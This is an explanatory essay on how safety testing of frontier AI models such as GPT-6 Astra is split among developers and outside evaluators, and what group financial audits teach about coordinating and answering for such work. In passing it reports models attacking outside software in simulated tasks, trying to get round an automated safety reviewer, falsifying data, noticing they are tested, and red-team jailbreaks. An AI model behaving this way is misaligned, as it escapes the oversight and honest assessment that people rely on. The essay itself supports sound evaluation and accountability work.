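# Dividing frontier AI safety evaluations among several evaluators and keeping them coherent

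## How one model's safety testing is divided among many organisations

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Before releasing one, its developer usually tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm and whether it tends to act against its instructions. Most developers share this work with outside organisations. They hire specialist firms for some tests, let non-profit researchers run others, give government bodies early access, and publish the collected results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains results from nine outside organisations as well as the company's own.

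How these parties divide the work limits what anyone can conclude from the results. A risk can go untested because it falls outside every tester's assignment, and two tests of "the same model" may concern different versions of it. Little research directly examines how AI evaluators coordinate. Financial auditing has dealt with a similar problem for longer, since one accounting firm often signs an opinion on a corporate group while other firms examine some of its parts. Lessons from auditing may help identify where divided AI testing could go wrong, but they remain inferences until someone checks them on AI evaluators.

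### Basic terms

The developer, the company that builds the model, usually decides who tests it, when and with what access. A contractor is a firm that does part of the testing for the developer, normally for a fee. A non-profit evaluator is a research organisation that tests models without a commercial purpose. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its third-party assessors and that some decline it, so payment alone does not distinguish contractors from non-profit evaluators. A government institute is a state body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

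A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real systems. Astra solved 86, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developer or users, whatever its skill. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled it out more explicitly.

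Both kinds of test depend on the harness, which is the software around the model, consisting of its prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. When OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser in a laboratory, they ran it in the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, with web access and up to 64 subagents to which it could delegate work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some production defences, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. A good harness helps with elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. Evaluators can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers harmful requests that the public version would refuse. OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training or a different harness might draw out stronger performance.

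### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It rated Astra at the lower High level for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The table lists who did the testing behind the card. "Chain of thought" means the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers.

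| Tester | What it tested | Access | At whose request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (developer) | All three Preparedness categories, alignment, resistance to attack, and how far monitors can catch misbehaviour | Full, including helpful-only versions, chain of thought and internal safeguard policies | Its own framework |
| UK AISI (government institute) | Attacks on outside software in simulated cyber tasks; sabotage of AI safety research; four tests of reasoning that bear on monitoring | Raw chain of thought; a user interface that often omitted reasoning summaries; limited time | Not stated; AISI designed the new cyber test |
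| Apollo Research (evaluator of deceptive behaviour) | Deception and sabotage in six environments | A near-final version for three days, two of them with visible chain of thought | Not stated |
| SecureBio (non-profit) | Biological knowledge, laboratory-style tasks carried out by agents, refusal of harmful requests | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, and two configurations with safeguards | Not stated |
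| Irregular (security company) | Three suites of offensive cyber tests | Model version not stated; tests ran without public internet | Worked with OpenAI |
| Gray Swan (security company) | 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads | A version with safeguards on | In collaboration with OpenAI |
| Four unnamed private companies | Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round the model's refusals | A testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request | OpenAI's testing programme |

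The last column is the weakest because OpenAI describes each outside evaluator's methods and findings at some length but seldom records who asked for the test or who decided its scope. Readers therefore cannot tell whether SecureBio chose to test refusals or OpenAI asked it to, which affects how independent the test was.

### Four ways of dividing the work

The most visible division in the table is by risk. SecureBio took biology, Irregular took offensive hacking, Apollo took deception and Gray Swan took hidden instructions. This gives each subject to people who know it, but someone has to hold the complete list of subjects and check it for gaps. In the part of the card on AI self-improvement, every result comes from OpenAI's own runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, the non-profit METR ran outside tests on automated AI research, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called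 METR's findings consistent with its own low estimate of the risk. A tester's name on a card doesn't reliably show what it covered, because the same tester may work on different subjects for different models. AISI worked on alignment and monitoring for Astra, while for Claude Opus 5 Anthropic lists the institute's contribution as cyber range testing, in which a model attacks a practice network.

Several organisations can also share the work of building, running, scoring and interpreting a single test. One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, written and reviewed by PhD-level virologists. OpenAI ran the test on Astra, which answered 55.78% of the questions correctly, and compared that score with a threshold of 31%. The threshold was based on SecureBio's trial of the questions with 36 virologists, in which the 78th percentile score was 30.8%. OpenAI rounded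 that figure and used it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. OpenAI then decided how to interpret a score above the threshold.

For a newer test, the drug-discovery company Velocity Bio supplied unpublished laboratory measurements on 411 mutations of a human protein. OpenAI turned them into a prediction task and chose a provisional danger threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also changed the scoring of SEC-bench Pro, which tests the ability to find software flaws. It found that the public grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, so it added an AI agent to check the causes and told the test's maintainer. Until others adopt the change, OpenAI's scores and those from the public grader will come from slightly different tests.

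Readers of a system card cannot always see these handovers. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after release, according to the changelog, to credit the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) for its part in a virology test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also found gaps when it compared developers' reports with STREAM, a list of what developers should disclose about each chemical or biological test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for another test of biological risk. The best-documented test in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. Developers also differed in how they reported SecureBio's virology test. The models compared are from 2025, and reporting may have improved since.

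Differences in access also divide the work, though less visibly. OpenAI's own attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which the company says makes weaknesses easier to find. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences. The four outside companies could see where a request had been blocked, which ordinary users can't, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The two results are compatible, since the groups had different access and may have worked at different times and to different standards of what counts. But a reader who saw only the outside result would overestimate the safeguards. Access also limits comparison with earlier models. Apollo did not have GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison for how often Astra mentioned being tested.

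Finally, the evaluators tested different versions of the model at different times. Apollo tested a near-final Astra, SecureBio tested several pre-release versions, and Gray Swan tested one with safeguards on. Any of these may differ from the version the public received. This difference mattered for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. According to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer concluded that outsiders had only OpenAI's word. That is a little strong, since other outside testers had looked, but OpenAI had engaged those testers and reported their findings itself.

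Tests change over time, as models do, and results come out at different times, so any citation of "the evaluation of Astra" needs a date. On 22 September OpenAI published results from a slightly updated set of alignment evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round an automated safety reviewer in 7.3% of runs at maximum effort on the new version, compared with 5% on the old one. AISI published its own account of Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. The next day OpenAI added results for "dots", always-on agents that run Astra in a new harness, after repeating selected alignment tests on them.

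### Why the work is divided, and who should do what

The most obvious reason to divide the testing is that expertise is scarce. It takes practising virologists to write questions that only a practising virologist can answer, and few AI companies employ many. Some tests may also need classified information. For example, testing whether a model could help design an advanced biological weapon may draw on secret data about existing pathogens, which government staff can handle but most private staff cannot. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn against overstating this point in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, since much useful biological testing concerns laboratory troubleshooting and needs no clearance.

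Independence matters because a developer benefits from a favourable result. Outside testers only partly solve this problem because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, an evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies also has a reason to please them. Outside testers add staff and methods, but some work is too large for them. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, whereas Apollo had three days with the model.

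Thurnherr and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding who should build which test, starting with who is capable of building it. Some criteria concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs secret information, how urgent the test is, and whether the builder's incentives favour preventing the harm. Others concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works. Among capable candidates, they prefer those who would work quickly and efficiently and are independent enough for the risk. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, it matters more that someone else could detect a bad test.

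The possible builders are a government institute on its own, an institute working with contracted experts, third parties with grants, and the developer. Thurnherr and colleagues work through three cases:

- Can a model give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons? The test needs deep access and perhaps classified data, so they assign it to government institutes.
- Does a model help people with biological tasks using public information? This calls for an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model's help. They would fund several third parties to design such studies and perhaps oblige developers to design some too.
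- Can a model assist cyberattacks, as judged from its answers alone? They give the same answer as for uplift studies.

The Astra arrangements partly fit this scheme. An outside security company tested hacking, and a non-profit tested biology. But the card's section on biological capabilities contains no results from a government institute, even though Thurnherr and colleagues would reserve the most sensitive biological tests for governments. An institute may have run such tests without publishing the results.

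Nobody has yet measured whether following the proposal produces better evaluations. Its advice is based on reasoning and on an earlier comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries, in which public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive. Its contributors included staff of SecureBio, Apollo and AISI, who know the work well but whose employers have a stake in how it is divided. The proposal deals mainly with building tests, but its authors concede that building, running and interpreting them are hard to separate, because someone who did not build a test may not know enough about it to interpret its results correctly.

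OpenAI divides its outside testing into three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and makes its own claim about a capability. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran a test but do not repeat it. OpenAI used this form to assess how dangerous gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, might become if an attacker retrained it. Few outside organisations had the infrastructure to do that retraining, so reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel to work through biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and score how much it would help an expert and a novice.

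OpenAI lists both red teaming (the deliberate search for ways round safeguards) and its work with AISI and CAISI separately from these three forms. Its terms for third-party assessors affect their independence. Payment never depends on the result, but assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy before approving it. The contract excerpts it released treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

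### The group audit and its limits as a comparison

A group audit is an audit of a company with several parts, often done by several audit firms. For example, a manufacturer might have subsidiaries in Germany, Brazil and Japan and publish one set of accounts for the whole group. A lead auditor plans the work and signs the opinion on the group. Component auditors examine the subsidiaries, often because they know the local language and law. The lead auditor sends them instructions, and each returns a summary, called a reporting package, in place of its full records. The lead auditor must then judge whether the summaries are good enough to support the opinion.

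The lead auditor also has to set limits on error. Suppose mistakes of up to €10 million in the group's accounts would not mislead investors. If the auditors of three subsidiaries each let mistakes of €10 million pass, the group's accounts could be wrong by €30 million even though each subsidiary's looked acceptable. Auditors call this danger aggregation risk. To contain it, the lead auditor sets a limit for each subsidiary that is lower than the group's, known as component materiality.

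Much of this has a counterpart in AI testing. The developer corresponds to the audited company. SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo each handle one part of the assessment, so they resemble component auditors and can be called component evaluators. Their passages in a system card resemble reporting packages. Apollo's is two paragraphs long, although one of its tests alone involved 30,000 trials. No organisation acts as lead evaluator, planning the whole assessment and answering for its overall conclusion.

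For Astra, OpenAI came closest to filling the lead auditor's role, so the comparison with company audits is weaker here. Audited companies also pay their auditors, but the lead auditor is a separate firm that instructs the others. OpenAI arranged the outside evaluators' access and set the criteria for counting a jailbreak as serious. Its leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group, then drew the overall conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient for release, whatever legal duties apply to that decision.

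Another reason government institutes fit the scheme badly is that they are not the developer's subcontractors. AISI devised a new test for Astra and published its findings under its own name. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it did not go beyond its evidence and made "no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". A lead auditor who needed more would instruct a component auditor to investigate further, but nothing in the published arrangements gives anyone that power over AISI.

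No outside organisation was responsible for weighing one tester's findings against another's. Apollo saw little misbehaviour from Astra but considered this weak evidence about its alignment, because the model often remarked that it was being tested and the testing period was short. OpenAI used a wider set of tests and judged Astra better aligned than its predecessor. Both positions are defensible, but readers have to work out for themselves how to reconcile them.

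The deepest difference is that errors in accounts can be added up, because they are all measured in money. An overstatement of €3 million in Brazil and one of €2 million in Japan make €5 million. Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one Apollo test, and scored 0.40 on a protein task for which OpenAI had set a threshold of 0.60. These results can't be added up because "safe" has no agreed unit. OpenAI sets a separate threshold for many of its capability tests, but its card doesn't specify how much stricter each one should be to allow for a model that comes close to several at once.

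## Who answers for the overall safety conclusion

Results from different AI tests have no common unit, so someone has to judge whether together they justify a conclusion about the whole model. Financial auditors have two rules for who answers for this kind of judgement. Under sole responsibility, the lead auditor answers for the entire opinion, including the parts that other firms examined. Under divided responsibility, the lead auditor answers only for its own share of the audit, and its report names the other firm and states what share that firm covered.

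Suppose a carmaker's Brazilian subsidiary holds 20% of the group's assets and is audited by a separate firm. If the Brazilian accounts are false, a lead auditor that took sole responsibility answers for the failure. A lead auditor that divided responsibility could point to its own report, where it told investors that the opinion on that 20% was the other firm's.

### Sole responsibility

International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised), the international rule for group audits, makes the lead firm solely responsible. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, issues a UK version with some national additions. *ISA (UK) 600 (Revised September 2022) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) makes the partner in charge of the group audit "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting the standard. The partner can delegate work to component auditors but stays accountable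 for it. The signed report may mention component auditors only if a law requires it, and must then state that the mention does not reduce the lead firm's responsibility.

The standard also gives the lead auditor the means to meet this responsibility. Before work starts, the lead auditor asks each component auditor to confirm that it will cooperate and do the work requested. If the lead auditor has serious concerns about a component auditor's competence or independence, it must get the evidence without that auditor. When the results come back, the lead auditor decides whether the work was adequate and, if not, what more to do and who should do it. If the company's management restricts access so much that the lead auditor can't form an opinion, the lead auditor has to withdraw or, where it can't, declare that it has no opinion.

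Two of the required checks are directly relevant to AI testing. The lead auditor must confirm that the group's accounts include every subsidiary they should, which corresponds to checking a list of risks for gaps. It must also confirm that the figures a component auditor examined are the ones that went into the group's accounts. Similarly, if an AI evaluator tested a near-final model, someone would need to compare that model with the released version.

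### Divided responsibility

In the United States, a lead auditor can either keep full responsibility for an audit or divide it with another firm. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed there, has a standard for each case. A lead auditor that keeps full responsibility must supervise the other firms under AS 1201. If it divides responsibility, it follows AS 1206 and does not supervise the other firm, known as the referred-to auditor.

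A lead auditor can divide responsibility with another firm only under certain conditions. It must tell the other firm in writing that it plans to do so. The other firm must confirm in writing that it is independent and licensed, and must represent that it followed PCAOB standards. The lead auditor must also establish that the other firm knows the relevant accounting and reporting rules. If the lead auditor cannot meet these conditions, it must do the necessary work itself, limit or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

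The lead auditor's report then names the other firm and discloses how much of the group it audited, for example as a percentage of assets and revenue. In the PCAOB's sample wording, the opinion on that part is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". If the other firm had reservations, the lead auditor should mention them unless they are clearly trivial to the group's accounts.

Auditing rules let a lead auditor hand over responsibility for part of a group's audit, but the lead auditor must still make sure someone tests how the company combined the separate accounts, because errors can arise there even when each part is audited correctly. If the Brazilian subsidiary sells engines to a German one, for example, each audit firm may audit its own side correctly, but the group's revenue will be too high unless the company removes the internal sale.

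The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose standards cover most audits of private US companies, also keeps both options. Its new standard, SAS 149, applies to accounting periods ending on or after 15 December 2026. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SAS 149 is coming*, the old standard used "component auditor" for firms under either option. The new one uses the term only for firms whose work the lead auditor directs and reviews, and it places referred-to auditors outside the audit team.

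Few US lead auditors divide responsibility for an audit with another firm. They disclosed between 36 and 42 such audits of listed companies a year from 2018 to 2021, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2022). A lead auditor might divide responsibility when a company buys another business late in the year, or owns a stake in a business that has its own auditor. In such cases the lead auditor may have little chance to supervise the other firm.

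### Accountability and effort under the two rules

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISA 600, argues that disclosing the division of an audit could lead others to hold the lead auditor less accountable when the audit goes wrong. Bethany Courson, Keith Czerney, Jaime Schmidt and Anne Thompson tested this on US group audits, using 6,437 cases from 2000 to 2018 in which a company corrected accounts it had already published. Texas McCombs, the University of Texas business school, summarises their research in *For Divided Audit Disclosure, Benefits Can Outweigh Risks*.

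| Outcome | Auditor divided responsibility | Auditor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders sued the company after the correction | 17% | 25% |
| The lawsuit, if there was one, also named the auditor | 5% | 14% |
| The client dismissed the auditor within a year of an audit | 11% | 7% |

The IAASB therefore seems to be right about lawsuits, and Schmidt draws the same conclusion, but the numbers are small. Auditors divided responsibility in only 1.46% of the audits studied. If the share was similar among the corrected accounts, about 94 of them involved division, and the 5% represents a handful of auditors at most. Auditors also choose when to divide responsibility, and the companies where they do so may attract fewer lawsuits for other reasons. Finally, lawsuits measure blame after a failure, which is a poor guide to how carefully anyone worked beforehand.

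Dividing responsibility may shift blame as well as reduce it. Cao (2020), in *When assuming less responsibility backfires*, studied how jurors judge the lead firm after a failed group audit. Dividing responsibility lowered the lead firm's liability when the failure was in the other firm's part of the audit and raised it when the failure was in its own. No one has tested whether this holds for AI evaluations, but if it does, a clear statement of who covered what would reduce developers' blame for an evaluator's mistakes and increase it for their own.

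The evidence on effort is weaker still. A firm that answers for only part of a result may be tempted to do less and rely on the others' work, which economists call free-riding. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* makes this argument about joint audits, in which two firms share the audit of one company and either can save money by working less. In a group audit, each firm usually examines its own subsidiary, so it has less of the others' work to rely on. The argument therefore applies better to AI evaluators who test the same risk than to those who test different ones.

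Research on group audits gives little support to the idea that component auditors simply put in too little effort. Downey and Bedard, in *Does Information on Audit Participants Explain Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations?*, found lower audit quality on several measures when foreign auditors took part in the audits of US multinationals. But those audits took more hours, which suggests that low effort was not the cause. Neither this study nor the research on joint audits compares the effort of similar firms under sole and divided responsibility, so the effect of dividing responsibility on effort remains unknown.

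Sole responsibility can also fail in practice. The SEC's notice describes lead auditors who did little or no auditing and signed opinions based on other firms' procedures. In one enforcement case, the other auditors misrepresented their work to the lead auditor. PCAOB inspectors found significant deficiencies in about 32%, 38% and 42% of the foreign work they inspected in 2011, 2012 and 2013, all done for lead auditors by members of the six largest audit networks. The inspectors chose audits partly by risk, so these rates do not represent audits in general, and some signs of improvement appeared later as large firms supervised more closely. Still, a developer or lead evaluator's statement that it takes responsibility for outside tests gives little assurance unless it also examines them.

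### Naming the firms that took part

Investors in a US company usually saw only the lead auditor's name before 2017. Since then, the PCAOB has required the lead auditor to file a public document, Form AP, disclosing the partner in charge and the other firms that took part. The requirement was meant to make audits more transparent, and the lead auditor still answers for the other firms' work.

The form revealed how much of the work on some audits was done by firms other than the named auditor. *The use and characteristics of component auditors* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) gives the example of Monsanto, an agricultural company. Deloitte's St Louis office signed the audit, but five component auditors, including Deloitte affiliates in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, worked between 20% and 45% of the audit hours. Of the 3,675 US companies in the study, 37.6% had at least one foreign component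 auditor.

Investors seem to have made little use of this information. *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?* (Doxey, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) found little evidence that share trading or prices changed in response to the forms in the first three years, even when a form named a component auditor in whose work the PCAOB had found deficiencies.

An earlier study by Dee, Zhang and Lulseged (2020), *Audit Quality and Disclosures of Less-Experienced Participating Audit Firms in PCAOB Filings*, found that share prices did fall when filings revealed the participation of less experienced firms. Investors also gave less weight to the companies' later earnings figures. Audit fees did not rise afterwards, which suggests that clients did not demand better audits. The two studies' findings can both be right, because the earlier one concerns an unusual group of auditors. Dee and colleagues warn against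 applying their findings to all participating firms.

Burke and colleagues studied the forms and found no link between the mere use of component auditors and later corrections to the accounts. But when component auditors worked a larger share of the hours, corrections were more likely, audits took longer and fees were higher. These links appeared mainly where the component auditors were less competent, or where they worked in countries with weak English or a large time difference from the lead auditor. Competent firms in such countries did better. Companies that need a lot of foreign audit work may also be harder to audit. The researchers adjusted for size and complexity but could not rule out every such difference.

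Form AP also has gaps. Nearly 97% of filings gave component auditors' hours as a range, and firms were listed separately only if they accounted for at least 5% of total audit hours. According to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus Form AP*, that total excludes the hours of firms with which the lead auditor divided responsibility. When it issued that guidance, the PCAOB (2025) noted that inspectors find many mistakes in the forms.

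AI developers already provide some of this disclosure by naming many outside evaluators in their system cards, but the audit research suggests that names alone would help readers little. Readers would benefit more from knowing how much of the safety conclusion depends on each evaluator's work and whether that evaluator had the skill, time and access to do it. A name also doesn't show whether the developer vouches for the evaluator's finding or merely passes it on.

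### What AI law assigns to developers and evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025) all put the duties for safety testing on developers. They mention outside evaluators, or leave room for them, but don't make those evaluators answerable for an overall conclusion. The EU code is voluntary, though developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53 is binding and places its heaviest duties on large developers of frontier models, and the RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

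Under the EU Code, the developer identifies the severe risks its model could pose and tests for them. It must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators. The developer itself then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether to go ahead. It sends its reasons to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, with any available reports from the outside evaluators. The Code also requires the developer to assign responsibility for managing these risks within its organisation.

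SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but it does not have to hire any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

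The table compares these duties with those in a group audit under sole responsibility.

| Duty | Group audit | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Lead auditor | Developer, usually with some tests by outside evaluators | Developer, under its own published framework |
| Judging whether the evidence is enough | Lead auditor | Developer, which explains its judgement to the AI Office | Developer |
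| Deciding on release | The company publishes its accounts; the lead auditor can refuse a favourable opinion | Developer | Developer |
| Correcting an error found later | The company corrects its accounts | Developer updates the Model Report if its reasons no longer hold | Developer reports serious safety incidents, which a testing mistake alone would not be |

The second row contains the largest difference. In a group audit, an outside firm judges whether the evidence is sufficient and signs its name to the result. Under both AI regimes, the developer makes that judgement about its own model. This has some merit, because the developer knows the model best, can stop a release faster than anyone else, and can't blame its evaluators when something goes wrong. But it also means that a developer under commercial pressure decides whether the evidence against releasing its own product is strong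 enough.

OpenAI's leadership made the overall safety judgement for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI or Apollo had thought the collected evidence was too weak, it could have said so, but neither was issuing a formal opinion that it could have withheld.

### Two clean reports and one broad claim

A developer can publish a broader safety conclusion than its evaluators reached. In an invented example, a developer asks evaluator A whether its chatbot gives novices dangerous help with biology, and A tests this using only written questions and answers. The developer asks evaluator B whether the same model, working as a coding agent, sabotages its users' projects. Each evaluator reports "no concern within our scope". The developer then publishes "External evaluators found no concern."

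The developer dropped three words, which made the claim much broader than the evidence. A did not test agents and B did not test biology, so nobody has checked whether the model could work as an agent with biological design software, carrying out steps that it would only describe in a chat. A reader of the published sentence would reasonably assume that someone had checked this.

In this case, the developer set the two scopes and decided on release. A and B chose their tests within those scopes, and each judged its own evidence sufficient for its own limited finding. But nobody took on the duty of judging whether the two findings together were enough to support a claim about the whole model. A and B had not agreed to do it and may never have seen each other's results. The developer treated two favourable reports as if they already contained that judgement.

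The developer arguably held this duty all along, because it wrote the sentence and released the model. If it had signed the EU Code, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the biological risk was acceptable, and A's report on chatbot answers would be a weak explanation for an untested agent. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the developer would have a defence if it wrote the sentence in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A and B would have no duty in either place to object to the sentence, or even to read it before publication.

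Either auditing rule would have made the sentence hard to write. Under sole responsibility, a lead evaluator would have compared the two scopes with the full list of risks, noticed the gap, and either ordered another test or limited its conclusion. Under divided responsibility, the report would have named A and B, described what each had covered, and stated that the conclusions on those parts rested on their work alone. The lead evaluator would still have had to ensure that someone examined how biological knowledge combines with the ability to act. Proposals for a lead AI auditor would give that duty to an organisation outside the developer.

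Suppose that, a month after release, A discovers that its scoring program marked some dangerous answers as harmless. A withdraws its finding, but the developer's sentence is still on the developer's website. In a group audit, component auditors have to tell the lead auditor about later events that may require a change to the group's accounts. *Group Audits* (Sharma, 2026) says it is hard to collect this information from many countries before the lead auditor signs, and recommends requiring a prompt memo from every component auditor.

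A has no comparable duty unless its contract contains one, and a confidentiality clause might stop it from publishing the correction itself. The EU Code would require the developer to update its Model Report once it had good reason to think its case for accepting the risk had been seriously weakened, but this helps only if the developer hears of the error. B, whose own finding still stands, may never learn that the sentence it helped to support has lost half its basis.

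## How evaluators read the instructions they are given

A lead auditor who answers for the work of other firms, called component auditors, directs that work mainly through written instructions. Component auditors often return too little evidence, and Zhu and Phang (2024), in *How do lead auditor instructions influence component auditors’ evidence collection decisions?*, trace this partly to how the auditors read those instructions. In their account, component auditors do the tasks the lead auditor lists but seldom consider the purpose of those tasks.

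### Concrete and abstract readings

Psychologists distinguish concrete readings of an activity, which concern how to do it, from abstract readings, which concern why. For example, someone thinking concretely might describe cleaning a house as vacuuming the floor, while someone thinking abstractly might describe it as showing one's cleanliness.

Suppose a lead auditor asks a component auditor to check that a manager signed 25 sales on credit. A component auditor who reads the instruction concretely would look for the 25 signatures and stop. One who reads it abstractly would try to find out whether anyone controls who gets credit, and so might notice that the same manager also made the sales and look further, though the lead auditor didn't ask for that.

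Zhu and Phang interviewed 14 component auditors at the Chinese offices of the four largest audit networks. All 14 stressed the importance of following the lead auditor's instructions in detail. One manager said she always asks her staff to follow them strictly, to reduce the risk from inspections.

Some also said local circumstances changed how they applied the instructions. One manager complained that American lead auditors wanted detailed tests of even a small subsidiary, where drawing a sample from paper invoices could take a junior several afternoons. He took fewer samples in local audits. Another said lead auditors who don't know the business write instructions that are hard to follow step by step, so he tries to deliver roughly what they want. A senior auditor followed instructions only in general terms when deadlines were tight.

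The interviews are modest evidence for the theory, because auditors who fear inspection have a reason to describe themselves as obedient. The researchers also held the interviews in May 2022, after running all three experiments, so the interviews illustrate an explanation the researchers already had.

### A reminder of duty

In the first experiment, 59 senior auditors in China imagined auditing the Chinese branch of a hardware company. They read how the branch handled sales, cash receipts and bank deposits, together with typical instructions from a lead auditor and a worksheet of points to check. They then listed the evidence they would collect and the tests of controls they would perform. A control is a procedure a company uses to prevent errors, such as a manager's approval of credit sales, and a test of controls checks whether the procedure works.

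The researchers gave 33 of the auditors an added prompt in their instructions, asking them to write down a duty they had regarding the group audit opinion and one way to fulfil it through the evidence they collected. Two coders then counted the sound items on each auditor's list. They accepted items such as a flow chart of the main controls, and left out duplicates and vague entries such as "reports".

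The second experiment repeated this with 42 senior auditors in Australia. The third, with 94 senior auditors in China, also varied the instruction. About half the auditors read an instruction to think specifically about each control and list how it could be inadequate. The rest read an instruction to think broadly about all the controls together and list why they could be inadequate. The table gives the average number of sound items per auditor.

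| Auditors | Instruction | Evidence items, no prompt | Evidence items, prompt | Tests of controls, no prompt | Tests of controls, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 in China | Typical detailed instructions | 3.23 | 5.21 | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| 42 in Australia | Typical detailed instructions | 2.33 | 4.62 | 1.52 | 2.86 |
| 47 in China | "Think specifically" | 3.27 | 6.88 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| 47 in China | "Think broadly" | 5.22 | 5.58 | 3.87 | 4.00 |

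The prompt doubled the number of evidence items listed by auditors who had the specific instruction. It made no significant difference to those who had the broad one, because they already listed more without it. Zhu and Phang recommend that lead auditors keep their detailed instructions and add a reminder of duty. Their figures also support broadening the instructions, since the broad instruction alone raised the number of items from 3.27 to 5.22. Auditors given both the specific instruction and the prompt produced the longest lists, but their lead over those given the broad instruction and the prompt could be due to chance.

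It is less clear why the prompt works. In China, auditors given the prompt scored higher on a questionnaire about abstract thinking (15.12 out of 25, against 11.08 for those without it), but that score had no significant relationship with the evidence they listed. These auditors also worried more about regulators. Zhu and Phang believe this worry accounts for part of the effect, though their estimate is small and imprecise (0.03, with a standard error of 0.06). If they are right, a similar prompt may do less for AI evaluators, few of whom face anything like an audit inspection. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked auditors for a way to collect evidence just before they had to list evidence, so they had already started thinking about the task.

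The experiments also leave out much of what makes an audit difficult. The company was hypothetical, and the auditors listed tests without performing them, so adding another took only a line of typing. The researchers counted the items listed and assumed that a larger number of sound items meant better evidence. They did not measure whether the longer lists would have caught more errors.

Zhu and Phang cite earlier studies that found benefits in both abstract and concrete thinking. Abstract thinking made auditors more sceptical in Rasso (2015), while concrete thinking helped them take account of inconsistent evidence in the details in Backof and colleagues (2018). Both findings seem plausible, because an auditor who thinks about the purpose may notice a necessary test that nobody asked for, and one who thinks about the details may notice that two dates don't match. AI evaluators need both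 habits, for example when they choose which attacks to try and when they read the logs for signs of cheating.

### When auditors change the instruction

Barrett, Cooper and Jamal (2005), in *Globalization and the coordinating of work in multinational audits*, found that a local office in Canada departed from its instructions by using a component materiality, or limit on error, four times the one the lead auditor had set. The office cited local conditions. Downey and Bedard (2019), in *Coordination and Communication Challenges in Global Group Audits*, give this as an example of how local firms adapt a global network's methods to their circumstances.

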